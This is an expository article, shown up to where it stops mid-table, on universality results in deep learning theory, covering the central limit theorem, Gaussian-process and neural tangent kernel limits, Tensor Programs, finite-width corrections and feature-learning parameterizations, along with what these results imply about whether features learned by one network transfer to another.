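# Universality results in deep learning theory and what they say about learned features and behaviour

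## What a universality claim says

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the pixel values of an image, and passes it through the layers in order. Each layer multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to every entry. Each entry of the resulting list is the output of one neuron. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The number of neurons in a hidden layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. The lists that the hidden layers produce for a given input are the network's hidden representations of that input.

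Training begins from random weights. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on a set of training examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Test loss is the same measure on examples not used in training.

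Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide a deep learning system into its architecture, data, task and learning rule. All of these are explicit, and an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient. They think the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. Two networks may differ in size, random starting weights, the order of their training examples and much else. If all these details mattered for every purpose, a finding about one network would apply only to that network.

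A universality result gives us reason to think that some details do not matter for some purposes. The idea comes from physics and probability. In *E pluribus unum*, Tao (2012) describes it as the same large-scale laws emerging from many different small-scale dynamics, and adds that it does not yet have a satisfactory rigorous foundation in all cases. Physicists often explain it using the renormalization group, which a later section covers.

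### The four parts of a claim

A universality claim is the statement that an observable takes the same value, or follows the same law, for every system in a stated class, usually in a stated limit. Judging such a claim requires knowing the class, the observable, the limit, and the status of the evidence. If any of these is missing, the claim becomes hard to test, because its defenders can always attribute a counterexample to a system outside the class or a size too far from the limit.

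The theorem in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (Hu and Lu, 2020) contains every part of a universality claim. The class consists of two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and only the second is trained, and a simpler model that replaces the first layer's outputs with Gaussian variables of matching mean and covariance. The observables are the training error and the test error. The paper proves, under nine listed assumptions, that these agree across the class in the limit where the input dimension, the width and the number of training examples go to infinity at fixed ratios.

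### The central limit theorem

The oldest example of universality is also the easiest to check by hand. One sum adds the scores from 100 fair coin flips, with +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Another adds 100 numbers drawn uniformly from the interval between −√3 and √3, which gives each draw the same mean (0) and variance (1) as a coin flip. A flip has only two possible values and a draw can take any value in the interval, but the sums have nearly the same distribution. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and each exceeds 11 with a probability of about 13.6 percent, as does a normal variable with that mean and standard deviation.

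The central limit theorem is a universality result. If X₁, …, Xₙ are independent draws from one distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the distribution of (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/√n approaches the standard normal distribution as n grows. The class is every distribution with that mean and variance, the observable is the distribution of the rescaled sum, the limit is n → ∞, and the evidence is a theorem. An introduction to universality by Purdue University notes that infinite variance can lead to other limiting laws, and that no single term may dominate the sum. Independence can be relaxed but not dropped entirely. *A generalization of the Lindeberg principle* (Chatterjee, 2006) gives a simple counterexample in which all the terms are copies of one random variable. If that variable is a coin flip with values 1 and −1, the sum of 100 copies is either 100 or −100, so its distribution is not close to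 normal.

The agreement between systems seen in the sum of the 100 terms does not hold for the largest term. For the coins, the largest term is 1 unless all 100 flips come up tails. For the uniform draws it averages about 1.7, and for 100 draws from a standard normal distribution, which also has mean 0 and variance 1, about 2.5. Maxima can still have limiting laws. Purdue University gives the classical theorem that if the rescaled maximum of many independent draws settles to a limit, it follows a generalized extreme-value distribution. The family's shape parameter takes different values for uniform and normal draws. The coin has no such limit because its maximum is almost always 1.

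So universality is a property of an observable, not of a system. Coins and uniforms are in the same universality class for their sum but not for their maximum. Even the sum is universal only down to a certain resolution. The coin sum is exactly 0 about 8 percent of the time, while the uniform sum has probability zero of being exactly 0.

### Why the sum forgets its terms

Lindeberg's proof of the central limit theorem, from the early 1920s, shows where the agreement comes from, and mathematicians still prove universality in much the same way. The version here follows Chin (2021), *A Short and Elementary Proof of the Central Limit Theorem by Individual Swapping*. It compares the terms X₁, …, Xₙ with a second set of independent variables Y₁, …, Yₙ that have the same mean and variance. Chin uses normal variables for the second set, but the comparison works equally well between coin flips and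 uniform variables. The proof replaces X₁ with Y₁, then X₂ with Y₂, and so on through Xₙ. The task is to show that all n swaps together barely change the average value of f(sum/√n), where f is any smooth function with bounded derivatives. If the averages agree in the limit for every such f, the distributions agree too.

Consider the swap of one term. Let S be the sum of all the other terms, divided by √n. A Taylor expansion around S gives

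f(S + X/√n) = f(S) + f′(S)·X/√n + f″(S)·X²/(2n) + remainder,

and the same line holds with Y in place of X. Take averages of both and subtract. The f(S) terms cancel. Because X and Y are independent of S and have equal means, the f′ terms cancel, and because they have equal variances, so do the f″ terms. Only the remainders survive, and each is of order 1/n^(3/2) when the third moments are finite. There are n swaps, so the total error is at most of order n × 1/n^(3/2) = 1/√n, which vanishes as n grows.

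In *A Simple Invariance Theorem*, Chatterjee shows that the two averages differ by at most C(E|X|³ + E|Y|³)/√n, where the constant C depends only on the test function f. For the coins and uniforms, the absolute third moments are 1 and about 1.3, so at n = 100 the difference is at most 0.23C. The true gap is smaller because both distributions are symmetric, so their signed third moments are both zero. A further step of the Taylor expansion then reduces the error to order 1/n for smooth enough f.

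Chatterjee extends the argument from sums to any smooth function of many independent variables on which no single variable has a large influence. The overall distribution of eigenvalues of a large symmetric random matrix is one example, since each entry moves it only slightly. The largest of n terms fails the condition because one term alone can decide its value, so the swap errors need not shrink as n grows. But Chatterjee also applies the argument to a different maximum, the highest value of the running total X₁ + … + Xⱼ, divided by √n. Each term has little influence on any of the running totals, and this maximum has the same limit for coins and uniforms, although the proven error bound shrinks more slowly, roughly as n^(−1/6).

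Chatterjee calls the smoothness requirement the method's greatest weakness. The independence requirement is a bigger problem for deep learning, because training makes a network's weights depend on one another and on the data. Mathematicians have relaxed it in some cases. For example, *The Critical 2d Stochastic Heat Flow* (2021) extends the principle to certain polynomials of variables with local dependence. But the argument applies most directly to quantities that start out random, such as inputs, initial weights, or layers that training doesn't change.

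### Three neighbouring ideas

Universal approximation is a separate subject from universality. The universal approximation theorems show that a wide enough network, given suitable weights, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. "Universal" here refers to the range of functions that can be approximated. The theorems do not show that training finds those weights, or that two trained networks have anything in common.

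Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, use "universality" for the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features, meaning identifiable patterns in their hidden representations. To turn this into a universality claim as defined above, one must specify the class of networks and the measure of sameness. Simon and colleagues report recent work in which the apparent convergence of representations depends crucially on the choice of metric.

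Laws can share a form without belonging to the same universality class. Purdue's example of extreme values uses daily rainfall at Indianapolis airport from 1950 to 2023, and fits separate extreme-value curves to the yearly and quarterly maxima, each with its own location, scale and shape. A common formula with free parameters is a weaker finding than a common law. In the central limit theorem, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation leaves no parameters to fit. In deep learning, test loss often falls as a power of network size, roughly as floor + coefficient × size^(−exponent). Two families of networks that follow power laws with exponents of 0.1 and 0.3 share a form, but they would need the same exponent to belong to one class in the usual sense. Their coefficients can still differ, much as the constants in Purdue's account vary from model to model while the orders of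 growth agree.

### Levels of observable and grades of evidence

The conclusions a universality claim supports depend on which properties of the network it concerns. Aggregate observables are averages over many weights, neurons or inputs, such as the test loss or the density of a matrix's eigenvalues. Function-level observables are the network's outputs on each input. Representation-level observables are the hidden activations and the features or algorithms that researchers infer from them.

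Simon and colleagues collect examples at each level. At the aggregate level, convolutional networks and transformers reach similar accuracy on image tasks when researchers match compute, data and training recipes. Agreement at the function level is much more demanding. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, show it by producing near-identical images from the same noise whether they use a transformer or a convolutional design. For representations, the evidence is the disputed convergence mentioned above. Models that give the same output on every input also have the same test loss on those inputs, but the converse is false. Such models can still compute their outputs in different ways.

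Evidence for universality claims comes in four grades:

1. A theorem, with stated assumptions and a proof.
2. A physicist's derivation, which calculates the result by methods that usually work but that nobody has justified rigorously for the case in hand.
3. A measured regularity, found in experiments without an accepted derivation.
4. An analogy, in which networks resemble some system where universality holds, and the resemblance is the argument.

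A claim's grade can change. Hu and Lu recount that the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, gave predictions for the Gaussian model that mathematicians later proved. A claim can also have different grades in different parts of its class. Hu and Lu prove the equivalence only for odd activation functions, meaning that changing the sign of the input changes only the sign of the output. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not odd, so for ReLU the equivalence is only a measured regularity. In their ReLU simulations, with inputs of dimension 200 and 600 training examples, the two models already nearly coincide, and they expect the theorem to extend to this case.

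The weakest universality claims are analogies. Simon and colleagues suggest comparing universality in deep learning to the renormalization group and to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar solutions. These analogies may turn out to be good guides to research, but they are not evidence about any particular observable.

### The inference from one network to another

The practical interest of all this lies in an argument with the following steps:

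1. Network A and network B belong to one universality class.
2. Membership in the class fixes property P.
3. Network A has P.
4. Therefore network B has P.

A universality argument is deductively valid, unlike an ordinary argument by analogy. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2018) describes an argument by analogy as one in which a source system resembles a target in some known respects and has a further feature, from which we infer that the target has that feature or a similar one. According to the paper, the consensus among philosophers is that such reasoning can only make a conclusion plausible enough to investigate. A universality argument relies on membership in a class instead of a vague resemblance, so its conclusion depends entirely on showing that the target belongs to the class.

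Philosophers of physics disagree about whether this burden can be met. Their main case is Hawking radiation, a faint thermal glow that theory predicts black holes emit but that is too weak to detect. Some laboratory fluids trap sound much as a black hole traps light, and experimenters have reported the corresponding radiation in them. Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg argued that such experiments can confirm the black-hole prediction, given universality arguments that the effect doesn't depend on what the system is made of. Crowther and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because it already assumes that the physics used to model black holes describes them adequately.

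*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) uses probability to argue that an experiment on one system, the source, can help confirm a model of another, the target. Suppose the universality argument linking them has a 50 percent chance of being sound. If it is sound, the models of the two systems are each correct with probability 0.9, and if not, with probability 0.3, independently in both cases. Before any experiment, the target's model has a probability of 0.6. Finding that the source's model is correct raises both the probability that the universality argument is sound and the probability of the target's model to 0.75. The target's model gains nothing if one was already certain that the argument is sound or that it is unsound. The calculation is correct, but it relies on a link between the two systems that needs justification, and *What is so special about analogue simulations?*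 (2022) finds the evidence for such a link weak in the case of black holes.

Crowther and colleagues limit their objection to targets that experimenters cannot access, and most networks are accessible. A researcher who doubts that a network of width 8,000 belongs to the same universality class as one of width 1,000 can usually train both, or train a series of widths and check whether the observable converges. The objection still applies to a network that is too expensive to train more than once, or that nobody has built yet. The researcher then has to argue that the network belongs to the class by checking a theorem's assumptions against the planned network, or by relying on a trend across smaller sizes to continue. A limit theorem without a rate of convergence helps little here, because it doesn't specify how large a network must be for the limit to be a good approximation.

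The premise that the class fixes P can also be false when A and B do belong to the same class. For example, sums of coin flips and sums of uniforms have the same limit. The largest of 100 coin flips is 1, but the shared limit doesn't justify predicting 1 for the largest of 100 uniforms, and that prediction would be off by about 0.7. The corresponding mistake with networks is to show that A and B have the same test loss, find a feature in A's hidden layers, and expect it in B.

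## Infinitely wide networks whose features stay fixed

Each neuron in a network adds up contributions from every neuron in the layer before it. When the weights are random and the layers are wide, each sum has many random terms, so the central limit theorem applies and many details of the weights stop mattering. The resulting theorems describe networks before training and, under one parameterization (a rule for how initial weights, layer multipliers and learning rates change with width), during training.

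### Why a wide random network is a Gaussian process

Consider a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and a single output,

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢ·x),

where φ is the activation function, uᵢ is the list of weights going into neuron i, and vᵢ is the weight from neuron i to the output. All the weights are independent random draws with mean 0 and variance 1. Each term of the sum depends on the weights of one neuron only, so the terms are independent and share one distribution. By the central limit theorem, f(x) approaches a normal distribution as n grows. The outputs at several inputs together approach a joint normal distribution for the same reason.

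A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The mean here is zero, so the limit depends only on the kernel K(x, y), the average of f(x)f(y) over random weights.

Deeper networks require another step, because all neurons in the second hidden layer receive the same first-layer outputs and therefore depend on one another. If the weights are normal and the first layer is held fixed, the inputs to the second-layer neurons are independent and exactly normal, each with covariance at x and y proportional to (1/n) Σᵢ φ(uᵢ·x)φ(uᵢ·y). This covariance is random because it depends on the first-layer weights, but it is an average over n neurons, so it approaches a constant as n grows. In that limit, the second-layer neurons are independent, and the same argument works for the next layer.

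Balasubramanian and Ross (2025), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, credit Neal with the one-layer result in 1996. They describe the 2018 papers by Lee and colleagues and by Matthews and colleagues as heuristic arguments and experiments for deep networks. Rigorous proofs now exist. Hanin (2023), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, gives one for any fixed depth and any activation function that grows no faster than a polynomial. The kernel follows from a recursion over layers:

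K₁(x, y) = C_b + C_W (x·y)/d

K_{ℓ+1}(x, y) = C_b + C_W E[φ(u)φ(v)],

where u and v are normal with mean 0 and the covariance that K_ℓ assigns to x and y. Here d is the input dimension, C_W sets the variance of the weights (C_W divided by the width of the layer before), and C_b is the variance of the biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums.

### The kernel is not universal

Take two inputs of length 1 at right angles to each other, a ReLU network without biases, and C_W = 2. The inputs to the first-layer neurons have correlation 0, so u and v are independent. For a standard normal u, the average of ReLU(u) is 1/√(2π) and the average of its square is 1/2. The average of the product ReLU(u)ReLU(v) is therefore 1/(2π), and the correlation after one hidden layer is (1/(2π))/(1/2) = 1/π, or about 0.318. For inputs that already have correlation ρ, the Gaussian integral gives

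ρ_next = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]/π.

The correlation rises from 0.318 after the first hidden layer to 0.494 after the second and 0.605 after the third. It tends to 1 as layers are added, so a very deep ReLU network of this kind hardly distinguishes the directions of its inputs.

If tanh or any other odd activation function replaces ReLU, the average of φ(u) is 0, so the average of φ(u)φ(v) is also 0 when u and v are independent. The correlation therefore stays at 0 at every depth.

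Both networks converge to Gaussian processes, but like the rainfall curves in the previous section, these have the same form without being identical. A wide random network therefore has Gaussian outputs, but the relation between its outputs at different inputs still depends on the activation function, the depth and the two variances. Activation functions fall into classes by how their kernels behave at great depth, which the section on the renormalization group covers.

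### Which weight distributions give the same limit

For a given architecture and activation function, the limit depends little on the distribution of the weights. This is universality in the stricter sense, and recent papers prove it with error rates, using several measures of the gap between the network's output distribution and its Gaussian limit. The Kolmogorov distance is the largest difference between the two cumulative probabilities. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability of any event.

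Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, and Balasubramanian and Ross use Stein's method, which bounds the distance to a normal distribution. Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, adapt Lindeberg's swapping argument, replacing the weights with normal ones layer by layer. In the table, L is the number of hidden layers and n is their common width. A Lipschitz function is one whose slope never exceeds some constant.

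| Result | Conditions on weights | Other main conditions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celli | Independent, with 5·2^(L+1) finite moments | Lipschitz activation, Gaussian biases, one input | n^(−1/2) in Kolmogorov and Wasserstein-1 distance |
| Balasubramanian and Ross | Independent, with all moments finite for this rate | Lipschitz activation, any finite set of inputs | Close to n^(−1/6^L) in Wasserstein-1 distance |
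| Giovagnini and colleagues | Independent, with three finite moments, Gaussian in the first layer | Bounded smooth activation, Gaussian biases, one input | n^(−1/2) in total variation and Wasserstein-1 distance |

With two hidden layers, the Balasubramanian and Ross rate is about n^(−1/36), so halving the bound requires a network 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) times wider. They attribute the slow rate mainly to their proof, which in exchange needs no condition on the limiting kernel, and they suggest that the optimal rate is presumably n^(−1/2). Celli obtains the n^(−1/2) rate, but the constant in the bound contains the factor 7·2^(4L+16), which is more than seven million for a single hidden layer, so the theorem establishes how fast the error shrinks but is of little use for estimating it at a practical width. Celli also lets depth grow with width, up to about (½ log₂ n)^(1/3) layers, which is only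 two layers at a width of one million, but notes that this restriction is not sharp.

The first layer is an exception to weight universality. Its sums run over the input's entries, whose number stays fixed as the width grows, so the central limit theorem does not apply to them. Giovagnini and colleagues assume Gaussian first-layer weights for this reason. The effect can be large when the two orthogonal inputs are (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, …), because each first-layer neuron then receives just one weight from each input. If the first-layer weights are coin flips between 1 and −1, ReLU turns them into 1 or 0 with equal probability. The average product is 1/4 and the average square is 1/2, so the correlation after one hidden layer is 0.5, compared with 0.318 for Gaussian weights. After two layers it is 0.609, compared with 0.494. The difference is smaller when the inputs' length is spread over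 many entries.

The Gaussian limit also requires the weights in later layers to have finite variance. Balasubramanian and Ross cite work in which weights with infinite variance lead to stable processes, which have heavier tails, and work in which the weights leaving a neuron share a random variance, which leads to a mixture of Gaussian processes. *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (2026) proves that the Gaussian limit also holds for convolutional networks when the weights have enough finite moments. These networks apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image.

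### Training as kernel gradient descent

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) extends the theory to training. Let a network with weights w take one gradient step on a training example x′. The step changes w by −η g ∇f(x′), where η is the learning rate, g is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, and ∇f(x′) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. To first order, the output at any other input x then changes by

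−η g Θ(x, x′), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). This formula holds approximately for any smooth model if the step is small enough. In general, Θ depends on the random initial weights and changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that in wide fully connected networks, Θ does not depend on the random initial weights and stays fixed as the weights change (recounted in Yang and Littwin 2021, *Tensor Programs IIb*).

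The one-hidden-layer network above shows why. Its NTK is

Θ(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(uᵢ·x)φ(uᵢ·x′) + (x·x′)(1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ² φ′(uᵢ·x)φ′(uᵢ·x′).

Each sum is an average over n independent neurons, so at initialization Θ approaches a constant as n grows. Training barely changes Θ, because the gradient with respect to uᵢ contains the factor 1/√n from the definition of f. One step therefore moves each neuron's input by an amount of order 1/√n, or around one percent at width 10,000. The output still changes by order 1, because each of the n neurons contributes a change of order 1/n and gradient descent aligns these changes. After any fixed number of steps, every hidden activation is still within order 1/√n of its starting value, and Θ keeps its initial limit.

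Training therefore follows a linear equation. With squared loss and very small steps, the outputs on the training set approach the labels Y as

f_t − Y = e^(−ηΘt)(f₀ − Y),

where Θ is now the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. If that matrix is invertible, the network ends up fitting every training example. Its final output at a new input x is

f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)),

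with X the training inputs. This is kernel regression plus a contribution from the random initial output f₀. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights share Θ and agree on the training set, but they can still disagree on new inputs because their f₀ differ. At the function level, the limit fixes the distribution of the trained network's outputs. It fixes each individual output only if f₀ is zero.

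The kernel also determines how learning on one input affects another. For a ReLU network and two orthogonal inputs x and y of length 1, Θ(x, x) = 1 and Θ(x, y) = 1/(2π), so a training step on x that raises the output at x by 1 raises the output at y by about 0.16. With an odd activation function, the step leaves the output at y unchanged.

### Tensor Programs and almost any architecture

Each architecture once needed its own proof of this kind. To avoid this, Greg Yang's *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) introduced tensor programs, a common language for describing networks. A basic tensor program is a list of vectors of length n. Each new vector comes from either multiplying an earlier vector by a random matrix or applying a function, entry by entry, to earlier vectors.

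Simple rules describe how such a program behaves as n grows. The entries of each vector act like independent draws from one distribution. Multiplying a vector by a matrix produces normally distributed entries. If the program multiplies two vectors h and h′ by the same matrix, the covariance of the results is the average product of the entries of h and h′. If it uses independent matrices, the results are independent. The rules also cover programs that use a matrix repeatedly, such as recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step, and convolutional networks.

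To extend the NTK result, Yang and Littwin write all of training as one long program. This is difficult because computing gradients involves multiplying by the transpose of each weight matrix, and a matrix is not independent of its transpose. For a random matrix W whose entries have variance 1/n, each entry of WWᵀx is the matching entry of x times a sum of squared weights that tends to 1, plus a remainder that tends to a normal variable. Treating Wᵀ as independent of W would lose the first term, and Yang and Littwin point out that the calculation would then predict that the output never changes during training.

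Their theorem has the following conditions:

1. A tensor program, with an extra instruction for averaging a vector's entries, can express the network, and its entrywise functions have derivatives that grow no faster than a polynomial.
2. The network uses the NTK parameterization: trainable weights start as independent standard normal draws, and the network multiplies them by 1/√n, or by 1/√d in the input layer.
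3. Training uses stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time, with a fixed learning rate and a continuous loss function.
4. The architecture (including its depth), the data and the number of training steps stay fixed as n → ∞.

Under these conditions, the output at every input and every step converges to the result of kernel gradient descent with the initial NTK. Yang and Littwin call this "architecturally universal". Their examples include recurrent, convolutional, residual and graph networks, batch normalization and attention. They say the result extends easily to larger batches and to layers whose widths grow at fixed ratios. With momentum, the kernel generally changes from step to step. Each architecture has its own kernel, so only the form of the training equation is universal.

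The theorem does not say how fast the error shrinks as width grows. For networks before training, *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) proves an error bound of order 1/√n at width n for programs with shared weights, assuming Gaussian weights and Lipschitz functions.

Attention is the weakest case on the list. An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, scores how relevant each position in a sequence is to every other position and uses the scores to take weighted averages. Each score is a sum of n products. Standard transformers divide it by √n, which by the central limit theorem leaves a random number of order 1. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, explain that Yang's Gaussian limit divides by n instead, so all scores go to zero and the layer weights every position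 equally. With the standard scaling and a fixed number of attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism), they prove that the output is Gaussian for any fixed values of the random scores, but not overall. The argument for deep networks relied on the covariance settling to a constant, and here it stays random however wide the layer is. Taking infinitely many heads restores the Gaussian limit, but practical transformers typically have between 1 and 128.

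### What frozen features cost

In the kernel regime, training changes a network's hidden representations only by amounts that shrink to zero as width grows. A feature that a researcher finds in the hidden layers was therefore already there at random initialization, and training on one task cannot prepare those layers for another. The universality results are strong here partly because the hidden representations stay fixed.

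A simple example shows how many training examples a kernel method can require. Suppose each input is a list of 30 signs, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is the product of three of them. The learner does not know which three. The 4,060 possible triples give 4,060 label functions, which are orthogonal, meaning that the average product of any two is 0. After training on N examples, a kernel method's prediction is a weighted combination of N functions, Θ(·, x₁) to Θ(·, x_N). These functions depend on the training inputs but not on the labels, so they are the same whichever triple is correct. Because they span at most N dimensions, the squared error averaged over the triples is at least 1 − N/4060, where always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. With 1,000 examples, the error is at least 0.75. A random initial output adds at most one dimension, and the bound holds for any fixed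 kernel, whatever the architecture.

A learner that can choose its features needs far fewer examples, because it could test every triple against the data. A wrong triple matches all the labels of 20 random examples with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, so the correct triple is almost certainly the only one left. With 300 signs instead of 30, a kernel method needs more than two million examples to reduce the average error to one half, while the search needs about 30 examples.

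The comparison proves a gap between fixed and chosen features, but it does not prove that gradient descent on a real network finds the three signs, which depends on the details of training. Fixed kernels also retain some information about architectures. Sakai and colleagues cite evidence that, across architectures, the accuracy of Gaussian-process predictions correlates well with that of trained networks. The features stay fixed because of the NTK parameterization. Other parameterizations give infinite-width limits that learn features, as the next section discusses.

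### Corrections at finite width

Real networks have finite width n, and the leading corrections to the infinite-width limit are in powers of 1/n. In the one-hidden-layer network, a training step changes each neuron's term in the NTK by order 1/√n, with a sign that depends on the random output weight vᵢ. These changes mostly cancel in the average, so the kernel changes by order 1/n. Feature learning in this parameterization is therefore a small correction to the limit.

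Depth makes the corrections larger. The simplest example is a deep linear network, which has no activation function, with L hidden layers of width n and normal weights scaled to keep the average output variance at 1. For a given input, each layer multiplies the average squared activation by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n. The output is normal once these factors are fixed, so its average fourth power is 3(1 + 2/n)^L. A normal variable with variance 1 has an average fourth power of 3. The excess is

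3[(1 + 2/n)^L − 1] ≈ 6L/n when L/n is small.

A network with 10 layers of width 1,000 and one with 100 layers of width 10,000 both have an excess of about 0.06. A network with 100 layers of width 100 has an excess of about 19, and the Gaussian limit describes it poorly.

Hanin proves a general version for nonlinear networks using cumulants, which are all zero beyond the second for a normal variable. At fixed depth, the fourth cumulant of the output is at most of order 1/n and the sixth of order 1/n², but terms of order 1/nᵏ often grow with depth like Lᵏ. For the ReLU and tanh classes of activation function, with weight variances tuned so that the kernel behaves well at large depth, the leading corrections to the cumulants up to the eighth depend on depth and width only through L/n. Hanin calls this ratio the effective depth and conjectures that the pattern is universal. These proofs make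 rigorous several key ideas that Roberts, Yaida and Hanin had developed in an earlier monograph at a physicist's level of rigour. The ratio also affects training. For the tanh class, Hanin proves that the variance of the gradients in the first layer grows like L/n, which makes some gradients far larger than others.

If depth L and width n grow together at a fixed ratio, the kernel never becomes constant. *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit* (Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues, 2026) studies this limit for deep linear networks before training. For one input, its formulas imply that the logarithm of the ratio of the kernel value to its starting value is normal with mean −L/n and variance 2L/n. At L/n = 1, the kernel value in a typical random network is between about 0.09 and 1.5 times its starting value, even though the average over random networks does not change.

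The accuracy of the infinite-width kernel also depends on the number of inputs. Li and colleagues find that the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix for m inputs depend on Lm/n. In their simulation, with 5 layers of width 10,000 and 200 orthogonal inputs, L/n is only 0.0005, but Lm/n is 0.1. The infinite-width kernel matrix would have all its eigenvalues equal to 1, whereas their limiting law gives eigenvalues from about 0.5 to 1.8. The infinite-width kernel can therefore be accurate for any single pair of inputs but noticeably wrong for the whole matrix, which kernel regression has to invert.

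## Infinitely wide networks that learn features

If the factor in front of the output is smaller than the 1/√n of the NTK parameterization, training can change the hidden representations even at infinite width.

### What the output multiplier decides

Take the one-hidden-layer network of the previous section, with a general power of the width in front:

f(x) = n^(−a) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢ·x).

The NTK parameterization has a = 1/2. Let λ be the learning rate and g the slope of the loss with respect to the output. One gradient step on an example x moves the incoming weights of neuron i by

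−λ g n^(−a) vᵢ φ′(uᵢ·x) x.

This changes the neuron's term in f by order λn^(−2a). Gradient descent aligns the changes of all n neurons, so the output moves by order λn^(1−2a). If training is to make the same progress per step at every width, this must be of order 1, which requires a learning rate of order n^(2a−1). With that rate, each neuron's weights move by order

n^(2a−1) × n^(−a) = n^(a−1).

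For a = 1/2, the weights move by the 1/√n of the previous section, which is 1 percent at n = 10,000. For a = 3/4, they move by about 10 percent at that width, and the movement still tends to zero as n grows. For a = 1, the learning rate grows in proportion to n, and the weights move by order 1 at every width. Above a = 1, the movement grows with width and training becomes unstable.

The difference shows in a case small enough to solve, where φ(u) = u, the inputs are single numbers, and the only training example has input 1 and label 1. The starting weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Gradient descent changes u in proportion to v and v in proportion to u, so with very small steps every neuron's u + v grows by a common factor m while its u − v shrinks by the same factor. The average of uv over a wide network is (m² − m⁻²)/2. With the multiplier 1/n, training stops when this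 average reaches 1, which gives m² = 1 + √2 and m ≈ 1.55. With the multiplier 1/√n and 10,000 neurons, the average only has to reach 0.01 (if the random initial output happens to be 0), which gives m ≈ 1.005. Both networks fit the example, but the weights change by about half in the first and by half a percent in the second.

### The mean-field limit

With the multiplier 1/n, the output is an average of vφ(u·x) over the neurons. At infinite width it depends only on the distribution ρ of the pair (u, v) across neurons. The update of each neuron uses its own weights and the slopes g, which all neurons share. The current distribution therefore determines the output, the output determines g, and g determines how every neuron moves and what the next distribution is. For very small steps this becomes an equation for ρ alone:

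∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ), where Ψ(u, v) is the average of g(x)vφ(u·x) over the training examples.

Each neuron moves downhill on Ψ, and Ψ changes as the distribution of neurons changes. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen; Chizat and Bach; and Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden developed this mean-field description for one hidden layer in 2018. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) proves a version for gradient steps of finite size. For any fixed number of steps, the network's output at every input converges, as width grows, to the value given by the evolving distribution.

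This limit determines more of the learned function than the kernel limit does. Before training, the output has order 1/√n and vanishes as the width n grows, so no random f₀ remains. Two infinitely wide networks with different random starting weights, trained on the same examples in the same order, agree on every input, including those outside the training set.

The limit also constrains individual neurons, but only statistically, because they behave as independent draws from ρ. If one neuron in a thousand becomes a detector for some pattern in the limit, a network of width 4,000 will have about four such detectors on average and about a 2 percent chance of having none. At width 500, the chance of having none is about 61 percent. A detector found in a wide network may therefore be missing from a narrow one even when the limit describes both well.

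Universality covers a narrower class of starting weights in feature-learning networks than in the kernel limit, where only the variance of the output weights v matters. When a network learns features, a training step moves the input to neuron i by an amount proportional to vᵢ. The nonlinearity φ then acts on the result, so the average output depends on the whole distribution of v. Output weights drawn from coin-flip and normal distributions with equal variance therefore generally give different trained networks, however wide the networks are.

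### Which width scalings learn features

Yang and Hu classify all parameterizations of fully connected networks in which powers of the width n set each layer's multiplier and initial weight size, as well as the learning rate. They call a parameterization stable if the hidden activations start at order 1 and neither they nor the output blow up during training. It is nontrivial if training changes the output in the infinite-width limit. Their theorem divides the stable, nontrivial parameterizations by an exponent r, where training changes the last hidden layer's activations by order n^(−r). Those with r = 0 learn features, and those with r > 0 follow kernel gradient descent. No other limit is possible, including one that obeys a kernel equation with a lasting higher-order correction.

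The proof assumes that the activation function is tanh or a smoothed ReLU, and that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. Yang and Hu expect the result to hold for most nonlinear functions, but it fails for linear ones. If φ(u) = u and only the first layer trains, the hidden activations change by order 1, but the output still follows a fixed kernel.

Earlier the same year, Golikov (2020) connected the mean-field and NTK limits in *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*, and found that the mean-field limit approximates finite networks better than the NTK limit does unless learning rates are very small.

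The table lists three parameterizations, rewritten without multipliers so that each layer has an initial weight size and its own learning rate. Entries give the order in n for the input, hidden and output layers.

| Parameterization | Initial weight size | Learning rate | Movement of hidden activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the largest stable learning rate | 1, 1/√n, 1/√n | 1/n, 1/n, 1/n | 1/√n |
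| NTK | 1, 1/√n, 1/√n | 1, 1/n, 1/n | 1/√n |
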